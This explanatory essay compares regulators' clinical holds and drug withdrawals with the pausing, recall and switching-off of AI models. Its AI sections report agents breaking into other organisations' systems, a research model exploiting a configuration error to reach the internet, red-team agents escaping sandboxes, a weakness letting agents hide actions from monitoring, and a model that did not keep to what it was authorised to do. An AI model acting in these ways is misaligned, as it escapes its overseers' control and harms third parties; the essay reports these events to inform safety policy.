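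Stopping the trials could not help the boys who had already received the cells. Four of the nine French boys whose treatment had worked developed leukaemia, and one died. A later version of the virus had no enhancer of this kind. Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues reported in 2014 that none of the nine boys who received it had developed leukaemia after one to three years, although the earlier cases had taken up to five and a half years to appear.

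The class turned out to be too wide in one respect. Doctors have used similar retroviruses to treat dozens of children with another immune deficiency, caused by a lack of the enzyme adenosine deaminase, and the first leukaemia among them became known only in 2020. The danger therefore depended on the disease and the added gene as well as the virus, which nobody could have known in January 2003. The FDA lifted the holds one trial at a time, so it did not first have to determine what the danger depended on. When a third French boy fell ill in 2005, it stopped only the American trials in similar diseases.

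### Antibodies against nerve growth factor

Nerve growth factor is a protein that makes pain nerves more sensitive. Several companies developed antibodies that block it, hoping to treat arthritis and back pain without opioids. In mid-2010 the FDA stopped most trials of Pfizer's antibody, tanezumab, because some patients' joints had deteriorated so quickly that the joints needed replacing. In December it extended the hold to other companies' antibodies after another case of joint damage. Regeneron, which was developing one of them, told investors that the case had occurred in another company's trial and that the FDA saw evidence of a "class effect".

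All these drugs blocked the same protein, but nobody knew how that damaged joints. Patients who felt less pain may have overused joints that were already worn, or the protein may help joints repair themselves. The FDA halted trials of the drugs without waiting for an answer, but it let some trials in cancer pain continue, presumably because those patients had more to gain.

In March 2012 an FDA advisory committee voted 21 to 0 that development should continue. Animal studies then raised a separate concern about nerve damage, and the FDA did not lift its hold on tanezumab until March 2015, almost five years after the first hold. The new trials used lower doses and monitored patients' joints. Hochberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that serious joint problems still occurred at rates of about 38 and 72 per 1,000 patient-years on two doses of tanezumab, compared with 15 on ordinary anti-inflammatory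 painkillers. In March 2021, FDA advisers voted 19 to 1 that Pfizer's proposed precautions would not make the benefits outweigh the risks. Pfizer and its partner, Eli Lilly, stopped developing the drug that October.

In 2012 the committee voted that the drugs deserved more research, and in 2021 its successors voted on the results of that research. The class-wide hold delayed those results, but it also meant that doctors were looking for joint damage when people took the drugs again.

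### RSV vaccines for infants

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) infects the lungs and is especially dangerous for babies. In the 1960s, researchers tested a vaccine made from inactivated RSV, and it made the disease worse. In one trial, 80% of the vaccinated infants who later caught the virus were hospitalized, versus 5% of infected infants in a comparison group. Two vaccinated children died. The vaccine probably produced antibodies that bound to the virus without disabling it, along with an immune response that inflamed the lungs.

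In 2024 Moderna stopped dosing in a trial of two mRNA vaccines in babies. Severe RSV illness had occurred in five of the 40 who received a vaccine and one of the 20 who received a placebo. This difference by itself is weak evidence that the vaccines caused harm. If they had no effect and six of the 60 babies became severely ill, at least five of the six would be in the vaccine group about a third of the time by chance, because that group was twice as large.

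The FDA nevertheless put a wider hold on trials of RSV vaccines in children under two, and in children under five who had never had the virus, and discussed it publicly with its advisers in December 2024. It acted on only six cases because of the results from the 1960s. Its advisers also had to consider whether the concern applied to vaccines made in other ways, since earlier trials of live, weakened RSV had not shown the same effect. The hold did not affect approved vaccines for older adults, nearly all of whom have already had RSV. By the time of the December discussion, Moderna had decided not to develop its vaccine further for children under two. The FDA had set no date for the hold to end.

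### Regenxbio's two gene therapies

In January 2026 the FDA stopped two of Regenxbio's gene therapies after one participant developed a brain tumour. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* (2026) reports that the participant had received RGX-111, a therapy for the inherited disease MPS I. The other therapy, RGX-121, is for a related disease, MPS II, and Regenxbio was waiting for the FDA to decide whether to approve it.

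The two products add different genes but use the same kind of virus, AAV9, to carry them into the central nervous system. Unlike a retrovirus, AAV leaves most of the genes it carries outside the chromosomes, though a small share can be inserted into them. A single case does not prove that the treatment caused the tumour. In 2002 the FDA waited for a second case of leukaemia before extending its hold to other diseases. This time it acted on less evidence, but its hold was much narrower.

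### The CAR-T pauses of 2026

To make a CAR-T therapy, a company takes a patient's own T cells, modifies them to attack a chosen type of cell, and infuses them back into the patient. Doctors first used these therapies against blood cancers. In autoimmune diseases, the therapies are meant to remove the immune cells that attack the patient's own body.

On 24 August 2026 Novartis paused eight trials of its therapy rap-cel in autoimmune and neurological diseases after three patients died. Wu (2026), in *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns*, identifies the reaction as a rare form of runaway inflammation called IEC-HS. Two trials of rap-cel in leukaemia and lymphoma continued, according to Cyprus Mail's *Novartis pauses trials of experimental cell therapy after three deaths* (2026). People with those cancers would often die without treatment, so they may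 reasonably accept a risk that someone with arthritis would not.

Bristol Myers Squibb then paused trials of its own therapy, zola-cel, after what it called temporary, reversible inflammation. It had reported no deaths at that point. In October, according to the trade publication BioSpace, the company disclosed that a patient with multiple sclerosis had died 44 days after the infusion, the only death among 190 people treated in its early autoimmune trials. That is a rate of about 0.5%, but with a single case the true risk could plausibly be as high as 2.9%.

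Both companies make their CAR-T cells unusually quickly, and analysts at the investment bank William Blair suggested that this might cause the cells to multiply too much in the body. Georg Schett, who pioneered CAR-T for lupus, has a similar explanation for the Novartis deaths. In *CAR-T trial deaths do not deter lupus patients hoping for a cure* (2026), he points out that Novartis cut production from more than ten days to less than two, so patients receive less mature cells. He also complains that Novartis had not released enough detail for doctors in other trials to judge whether their own patients were at risk.

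If Schett is right, the class of concern is quickly made cells, and stopping all roughly 150 CAR-T trials in lupus would have been too broad. But this is still a hypothesis, and BioSpace's *Novartis pauses CAR T studies due to 3 deaths* reports that William Blair's analysts thought the patients' diseases, or a predisposition to severe inflammation, might also have contributed.

Other companies' trials slowed anyway. Cabaletta Bio (2026), which makes its cells by a standard method, told investors that fewer patients had enrolled in the third quarter, which it attributed partly to caution among patients and doctors. Enrolment had picked up again by early November. Another competitor, Kyverna, kept pursuing what could be the first approval of a CAR-T therapy for an autoimmune disease. Publicity can slow a whole class without an order, but the effect may fade before anyone has explained the deaths.

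By early December, no regulator appeared to have publicly ordered a halt to autoimmune CAR-T trials. The FDA may have acted privately, since it does not normally announce holds. In February, before the deaths became known, FDA officials promised to consider these therapies "on a case-by-case basis" and recommended long-term follow-up, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA signals tailored approach to ‘carefully shepherd’ CAR-T therapy for autoimmune diseases*. The paused trials had not restarted by 11 November. Bristol Myers said it had found the cause of its safety problem and hoped to resume in 2027. Novartis's chief executive also wanted to restart but gave no date.

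### What is a class of AI systems?

To stop a class of AI systems, a government would first have to define the class. It could do so by the amount of computation used in training, by measured abilities, or by what the systems do.

Training computation is the easiest to calculate. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the tokens are those in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 18 trillion tokens it needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which takes it over the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A developer can make this calculation before training begins. But nothing in particular happens to a model's behaviour at 10²⁵ operations, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation.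 The number also takes no account of safeguards. A limit on computation would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although they differ mainly in their safeguards.

A model's measured abilities indicate its danger more directly, but developers can test a model only after training at least part of it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, which it released the following month as GPT‑6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI was already using the model in research by then. Another company might use different tests or set the level differently.

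A definition based on function would cover, for example, every system that acts on the internet without a person approving each step. This definition comes closest to describing what the AI agents were doing when they broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but it would also include many weak and harmless programs. OpenAI's rule combines function with ability. The company requires its new monitoring system for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools, but only for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol.

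In 2003, the FDA stopped the use of retroviruses in blood stem cells, but not all gene therapy or all use of retroviruses. A similar definition for AI, combining ability, access to tools and weak isolation from the internet, would be harder to apply than a limit on computation, but it would include far fewer systems that have given no cause for concern.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Each company stopped only its own work, and customers could keep using its existing models.

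| Pause or decision | What stopped | What continued | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Other research and training | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, tests and internal use of its most capable models with tools | Products for customers | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
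| OpenAI, confirmed 28 September | The release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | GPT‑6 Astra | A decision not to release, so no end date |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Initial training of its next model; general release of some new models | Smaller-scale research and existing products | Training due to begin in January |

The August pause followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the attack, before the August pause, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work individually before letting it resume, much as the FDA had done with the retroviral trials. Many tasks involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August, and OpenAI gave safety research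 priority in moving to more secure systems. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

A month later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and errors in OpenAI's own systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these faults, blocked internet access during training and resumed after 11 days.

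OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. In an earlier pilot review, two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had resumed.

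OpenAI cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra before its public release. Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, said it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The cancellation prevented more exposure than the 2025 rollback of the GPT‑4o update, which came after millions of people had used the faulty version in ChatGPT.

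On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company is using the time to move staff to safety work and protect its models' weights against theft. No incident at Anthropic prompted the delay. Slowing down had already been discussed in a July open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei had urged the industry to slow down in an earlier essay in September.

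Two other measures concern models that Anthropic has already trained. It delayed the full internal use of one advanced model, and it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Scripps News reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, the pause covers only some newer models, until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse. The commentary also objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original training date and will not see the new one. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of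 more than a month in its October stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This makes it likely that the delay is real, but does not show that it is long enough.

### Does the gene therapy hold support a wider AI pause?

In 2003 the FDA stopped 27 American trials because two boys in Paris had fallen ill, without waiting for an injury in each trial. Supporters of a class-wide AI pause could make the same argument about AI agents. Systems from several developers have broken into other organisations' computers, and the developers use similar training methods. On this argument, governments should stop all such systems until each developer can show that its own are safe.

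One objection is that nobody agrees on what mechanism the AI systems share. The FDA could point to the same gene in both boys and to the virus that had switched it on. The AI agents may have broken into other systems because reinforcement learning rewarded them for completing tasks by any available route, but in some cases the more obvious fault was that testers had left a capable model connected to the internet. The class includes most advanced models if training is to blame, but only badly isolated ones if the connections are. In the second case, better isolation may be enough.

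The FDA has sometimes stopped a class of treatments without knowing how they caused harm, so the lack of a known mechanism in AI systems is a weaker objection than it looks. The agency stopped the nerve growth factor antibodies without knowing how they damaged joints, and it stopped the infant RSV trials after a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In each case it needed a good reason to expect similar products to cause similar harm. Break-ins by several developers' AI agents are a good reason to expect similar harm from other systems that can act online, but they give very little reason to stop a model that predicts protein shapes, however much computation went into it.

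The second objection, that no authority could order all developers to stop, is harder to answer. Every sponsor of an American trial needs an IND, so the FDA already had a list of the trials using retroviruses and the power to stop each one. No US agency has a similar list or power for AI. The directive against Fable 5 in June depended on export law and applied to one company's models. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market, but it is unclear whether this power lets it stop a company from training a model elsewhere.

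The FDA's authority did not extend beyond the United States. British regulators let a similar SCID-X1 trial in London continue because they thought the potential benefits to the children outweighed the risks. One of its ten patients later developed leukaemia. A class-wide stop can be useful even if it isn't worldwide, because it protects the people it covers. This is less true for AI agents, which can break into a computer in a country whose own developers have all stopped.

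The third difficulty is competition. A class-wide hold delays every American sponsor in the class, so none of them gains much on the others. A voluntary pause delays only the companies that join it, and William Blair's analysts noted that the CAR-T pauses could reduce competition for the companies that kept going. Amodei says that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If nothing else changed, a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over China.

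Amodei concludes that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless their safeguards had improved to match. American companies would then not fall behind each other by holding back, though they could still fall behind China. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence on the same day, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Both companies could benefit from rules they helped to write, but a law would let somebody else check whether they had stopped.

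The 2003 hold is a good precedent for a narrow pause on highly capable agents that can reach the internet from poorly isolated systems, with each developer allowed to restart once an outside examiner is satisfied. The FDA never stopped all gene therapy, so the hold offers little support for stopping all advanced AI training. Even the narrow pause would need a regulator that knows which agents exist and can order every developer in its jurisdiction to stop them, which the United States does not yet have.

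## Does withdrawal take the product out of use?

Withdrawing a drug ends new sales, but withdrawal often comes years after the first report of harm, and in only some of the countries where patients take the drug. A provider can switch off a hosted AI model for everyone in about a day, but people can keep using copies of an open-weight model.

### How a drug comes off the market

The simplest way to take a drug off the market is for the manufacturer to stop selling it. A regulator with doubts about a drug may ask the manufacturer to do this because forcing a withdrawal can take much longer. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, but it must first explain why and offer the manufacturer a hearing. In October 2020 it proposed to withdraw approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial failed to show that it worked, but the approval did not end until April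 2023. If a drug is an imminent hazard, the US health secretary can suspend its approval at once, as the secretary did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

Ending sales of a drug does not retrieve the packets already shipped. To get them back, the manufacturer has to recall them from wholesalers, pharmacies or patients' homes.

A trial therefore stays stopped while the FDA and the sponsor dispute a clinical hold, but an approved drug normally stays on sale while they dispute its withdrawal.

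### Years from the first report

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the broadest study of how long withdrawal takes. Onakpoya and colleagues searched World Health Organization records, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books for drugs withdrawn from 1950 to 2014. They found 644, then excluded herbal and over-the-counter products, drugs withdrawn for purely commercial reasons and a few others. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the first published report of the harm that later led to its withdrawal.

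| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The study measured the time until the first country acted, so patients elsewhere may have waited longer. Only 43 of the drugs (9.3%) left the market worldwide, while 179 (39%) left it in just one country. European countries withdrew 309 of the drugs and African countries 63, a gap that Onakpoya and colleagues attribute partly to weaker regulators and poorer monitoring in Africa. However, they did not know where each drug had been approved. A country cannot withdraw a drug it never allowed on sale, so some of these differences may not reflect disagreement about safety.

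Some countries keep using drugs that others have withdrawn. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that regulators have withdrawn in at least one market but that appear on national lists of the medicines a health system needs most.

The shorter delays for newer drugs are partly due to the study's dates. Because the study ended in 2014, it could include a drug launched in 2005 only if that drug was withdrawn within nine years, whereas a drug launched in 1965 had almost 50 years to be withdrawn. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that faster reporting of harm did not lead to faster action after the reports.

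Action is slow partly because the early evidence is usually weak. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal was reports of individual patients, which seldom prove that a drug caused an injury. Regulators and companies had results from randomised trials, or reviews of such trials, for only about 7%. Rofecoxib was one of the exceptions, but it was still withdrawn more than four years after the first worrying trial.

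### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999 for arthritis, acute pain and period pain. It relieved pain with less risk of stomach bleeding than older drugs such as naproxen. About 5,000 people had taken it in the studies submitted for approval, and the FDA saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes among them, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

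In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial comparing a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach ulcers but about five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, not because rofecoxib harmed it. The FDA discussed the results with its advisers in February 2001 and added them to the drug's label in April 2002.

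Merck was also running a second trial, APPROVe, to test whether rofecoxib could stop growths in the bowel from coming back. It compared a standard 25 mg dose with a placebo in 2,587 people, so a difference in heart problems could not be explained by the other drug protecting the heart. An independent committee monitored the results. In September 2004 Merck stopped the trial early because patients on rofecoxib were having more heart attacks and strokes, and on 30 September it announced it was withdrawing the drug worldwide.

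Merck withdrew rofecoxib without an order or a recall request from the FDA. It took the drug back from pharmacies, so patients could not fill another prescription, but it did not collect the tablets they had at home. The FDA advised those patients to talk to their doctors about stopping.

Many patients seem to have stopped taking rofecoxib soon after it was withdrawn. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of admissions to two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006, found that heart attack admissions rose above their usual range eight months after the drug's launch, and that the excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. The timing suggests that withdrawal reduced use, although two hospitals cannot show what happened nationally and something else may have changed at the same time.

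### Did the danger begin only after 18 months?

Merck said that the risk in APPROVe appeared only after 18 months of treatment. This mattered in court because it implied that people who had taken rofecoxib for a shorter time could not blame it for a heart attack. The New England Journal of Medicine had supported the claim by publishing a statement that the increase in risk "became apparent" after 18 months.

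In June 2006 the journal corrected the article because Merck had made a statistical error. Prakash (2006) reported for NPR that the correction deleted two references to the 18-month delay and weakened two others. The journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data did not show a shorter course to be safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006). The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that Merck still defended the 18-month threshold, while the cardiologist Steven Nissen found an increased risk after only four months.

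The trial's final results support Merck's critics. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) compared heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths in the two groups, including events after treatment stopped. There were 59 such events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and the relative risk did not change substantially over time. The harm may have started earlier than it appeared to. Few people in either group fell ill in the first months, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed until more cases accumulated.

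### How many people did rofecoxib harm?

David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, estimated for a Senate committee how many Americans had suffered heart attacks or sudden cardiac death because of rofecoxib (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). His lower figure, from a study of patients in California, was about 28,000. He considered 88,000 to 139,000 more realistic, and thought that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died.

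The higher range applies the relative risks from Merck's own trials to everyone in the United States who took the drug:

excess cases = patient-years of treatment × usual yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

The calculation can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. American pharmacies filled about 106.7 million prescriptions. If each lasted 25 days, patients took rofecoxib for a total of 7.3 million years. (The 25 days is an assumption, chosen because it reproduces Graham's result.)
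2. About 17.6% of the prescriptions were for the high dose, with a relative risk of 5 in VIGOR. The rest were for lower doses, with a relative risk of about 2 in APPROVe. The average of (relative risk − 1) is 0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1, or about 1.53.
3. Studies of similar patients suggest that 7.9 to 12.4 in every 1,000 would have had a heart attack each year anyway. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 88,000 to 138,000 excess cases.

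The estimate is too high if either of Merck's disputed claims is true. If naproxen protected the heart, the relative risk of 5 for the high dose is too large. If the standard dose was safe for the first 18 months, most of the cases attributed to it disappear, and these make up a little over half of the total. But according to Graham, a large study in 2002 had found that naproxen gave no protection. The journal's correction undermined the second claim.

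Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug center, called Graham's estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science" (KFF Health News, *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*). Merck's chief executive, Ray Gilmartin, told the same hearing that the available data did not allow any estimate (Pink Sheet, *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*).

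The calculation used the results of randomised trials, so calling it "junk science" is unfair, but its range is too narrow. The range reflects uncertainty about the usual rate of heart attacks but not about the relative risks. APPROVe's final analysis found a relative risk of 1.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 2.73, so the excess risk could have been as low as 17% or as high as 173%. Tens of thousands of cases is a reasonable estimate, but the data can't support a much more exact one.

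Worldwide estimates are weaker still. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* multiplies 16 extra events per 1,000 APPROVe patients by 80 million users, and suggests that the drug may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. But the APPROVe patients were meant to take rofecoxib every day for three years, and many of the 80 million must have taken it for far less time.

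### Why did the FDA not act first?

Graham told the senators that FDA managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. He said that six weeks before Merck withdrew the drug, they saw no outstanding safety concern, and that one of them called his study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September 2004, eight days before the withdrawal.

Graham blamed the way the FDA divided its work. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, so acting could mean admitting a mistake. In his view, the FDA also treated a drug as safe until the evidence of harm was at least 95% certain. Graham was a party to the dispute, but the 2002 label change supports his complaint that the FDA did too little, because by his account it had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

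### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. Patients receive it as a single infusion, so stopping shipments can protect only those who have not yet had it. By mid-2025, two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after the treatment. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, had stopped supplying it for patients who could not walk but continued to supply it for boys who could.

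A third patient died, this one in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same virus to treat limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. On 18 July 2025 the FDA put the company's trials for that disease on clinical hold, which is an order to stop them. For Elevidys, which was already on the market, the FDA began by asking Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company refused.

Sarepta argued that its data showed no new danger for boys who could walk, according to CGTLive (2025). Within three days, it decided to pause all US shipments from the end of 22 July. In a letter to patients and their families, Sarepta (2025) said the pause would give it time to answer the FDA's questions. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that the company also wanted to keep a good working relationship with the agency. A request from the FDA is hard to refuse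 for long, because the manufacturer will need the agency's cooperation later and the agency can suspend a biological product's licence if it believes patients are in danger.

The FDA was also investigating the death on 7 June of an eight-year-old boy from Brazil who had received Elevidys. American and Brazilian investigators concluded that the treatment did not cause his death. By 30 July, Sarepta had followed the FDA's recommendation to resume supplying patients who could walk, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

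In November the FDA approved a new label for Elevidys with a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about liver injury. The label limits the drug to patients aged four and over who can walk. AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) notes that the FDA removed the earlier approval for patients who cannot walk.

The new label restricts Elevidys to the group that Sarepta had wanted to keep supplying in July, which supports the company's judgement about who was most at risk. But at the time, the FDA did not know why the boy in Brazil had died. Waiting about a week to find out was a small sacrifice, even for patients whose disease gets steadily worse, because the infusion cannot be reversed.

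### Switching off a hosted model

Providers can withdraw a hosted model faster than a company can withdraw a drug because there is no stock to recall from pharmacies. OpenAI's rollback of the GPT‑4o update took about 24 hours, and Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's letter.

A provider can withdraw a model this quickly only if it controls every server that runs it. Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, so stopping a model completely may require their help. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to take particular care when a partner holds the weights, and to write into their contracts the right to restrict the service.

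Many people also use a model inside another company's product without knowing which model it is. If the model's developer switches it off, the product may fail or fall back on a different model. Failure may be dangerous if, for example, an emergency service relies on the product. Falling back on another model is safer only if somebody has tested the replacement.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, who wrote the paper in 2023, feared that such dependence would make companies reluctant to shut a model down. Microsoft and Meta had pulled Tay and Galactica before other businesses could build much on them. A company withdrawing an established model could break its customers' software and send them to a competitor. The paper therefore offers measures short of shutdown, many of which have rough equivalents in medicine:

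| What the developer restricts | Examples for a model | Nearest equivalent for a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or admit only an approved list | Limit treatment to certain patients, as with Elevidys |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Lower the maximum dose |
| Capabilities | Filter answers, or shorten the text the model can process at once | Change the formulation |
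| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or offer only specialised versions | Remove an approved use |
| All access | Take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it | Withdraw the drug |

An AI provider can enforce some of these restrictions better than a drug regulator can. After the FDA changes a drug's label, doctors can usually still prescribe it off-label, but a server with an hourly request limit will reject any request above that limit. Restrictions on users are easier to evade, because a blocked person can open another account.

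Partial measures can also fail when the attack is too broad. In one of the paper's invented cases, a powerful model's weights leak, and people use the model to find ways past the filters on a second company's hosted model. The second company considers keeping access for trusted customers, but realises that attackers could break into their accounts. It therefore shuts its model down completely, and restores it only after training new defences against the leaked model and testing them.

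The paper recommends setting triggers in advance and making some of them automatic, since a fault can spread before managers can meet. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the proposal and adds that it requires continuous logging and monitoring. Without that monitoring, a company can't tell when a trigger has been met.

### What have developers promised?

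Developers' retirement policies mostly deal with advance notice. OpenAI's policy allows it to retire a model early for safety reasons but does not require it to do so.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to an obligation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks become unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, so the strictness of the commitment depends on the company. Merck and the FDA also agreed that dangerous drugs should come off the market, but they took four years to decide that rofecoxib was dangerous.

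### Copies that nobody can recall

*Deployment Corrections* excludes models with open weights because the restrictions it describes are "largely unenforceable" once other people have the files. When Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, it did not try to withdraw the model itself.

Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers released in April 2024. They deleted it from the file-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a post that Android Authority reproduces, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back on the same two sites, according to 404 Media. Microsoft had released it under a licence that allowed copying, so the company had little legal ground to object.

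When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, another company, OctoAI, was already offering it to customers under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI had put the model on its servers almost as soon as Microsoft announced it. A customer who read about the withdrawal might not have realised that this was the same model. Microsoft withdrew the model because of a missing test, and no one had shown that it was dangerous. But if the test had revealed a serious problem, Microsoft could not have undone the release.

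More recent cases involve modified models as well as exact copies. In 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image generators, banned models made to imitate real people. By July users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Earlier that year Italy's data protection authority acted against the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as it had against ChatGPT in 2023. This could restrict DeepSeek's own service but not copies of its R1 model, whose weights the company had published. Within weeks the American company Perplexity released a modified version.

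If a manufacturer recovers 95% of a drug's stock, it prevents most of the remaining exposure, because patients will use up the other 5% or throw it away. But deleting 95% of the copies of an AI model may prevent very little use, because anyone who still has a copy can make more.

A takedown can still reduce use. WizardLM-2's largest version has about 141 billion parameters, which take up roughly 282 gigabytes at two bytes each, so few people could run it at full precision on a home computer. Most would need a company to host it, and hosts can agree to remove a dangerous model even though they cannot erase every private copy. Users may also lose interest as better models appear. These factors limit casual use much more than use by a well-funded group that wants the model for the ability that led its developer to withdraw it.

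## Which effects remain after exposure stops?

Even a complete withdrawal does not undo what the drug or model has already done. The body removes most drugs within days or weeks, but an injury can outlast the drug that caused it, and some gene and cell therapies stay in the body permanently. After a chatbot is withdrawn, its text may remain published and its code may remain in use, and people may already have acted on its answers.

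### How long a drug stays in the body

A drug's half-life is the time its concentration in the body takes to fall by half. If the half-life is h and the patient takes no more doses, the fraction left after time t is

fraction left = (1/2)^(t/h)

Half of a drug remains in the body after one half-life, and a quarter after two. Doctors usually consider a drug gone after four to five half-lives, when the body has removed 94% to 97% of it, according to StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs*.

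LC51-0255 is an experimental drug that lowers the number of certain white blood cells in the blood. In the trial described in *Dose-dependent reduction of lymphocyte count and heart rate*, healthy volunteers took it daily for 21 days. At the highest dose, 2 mg, its average half-life was 79 hours, or about 3.3 days.

| Days after the last dose | Share of the drug left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 3.3 | 50% |
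| 7 | 23% |
| 14 | 5% |
| 16.5 | 3% |

These are shares of the amount in the body when the volunteer stopped, which was much more than one dose. Each daily dose arrived before the body had removed the previous ones, so the drug built up. *Oral delivery of peptides and proteins* gives a formula for this accumulation:

accumulation = 1 / (1 − e^(−kτ))

Here τ is the time between doses and k is 0.693 divided by the half-life. For a half-life of 79 hours and a dose every 24 hours, the formula gives 5.3, close to the 5.5 that the researchers measured. After the last dose, the level takes almost two and a half half-lives, or about eight days, to fall by a factor of 5.5. A typical volunteer therefore still had about as much of the drug in the blood eight days after stopping as on the first day of the trial.

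Some people take much longer than average to clear the drug. In the lowest-dose group, the mean half-life was 95 hours, with a standard deviation of 43 hours. Five half-lives take about 20 days at the mean, but 29 days for someone one standard deviation above it. StatPearls also warns that this calculation assumes a healthy liver and kidneys and no interactions with other drugs. If the body clears a drug at half the normal rate, the half-life doubles. A drug that injures the liver or kidneys may therefore slow its own removal, so participants whose injuries caused the trial to stop may remain exposed for longer.

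### Why an injury can outlast the drug

A drug's half-life doesn't measure how long the patient takes to recover, because some injuries remain after the drug is gone. One of the men who received TGN1412, for example, permanently lost tissue on his fingers and toes, even though the antibody cleared from his blood.

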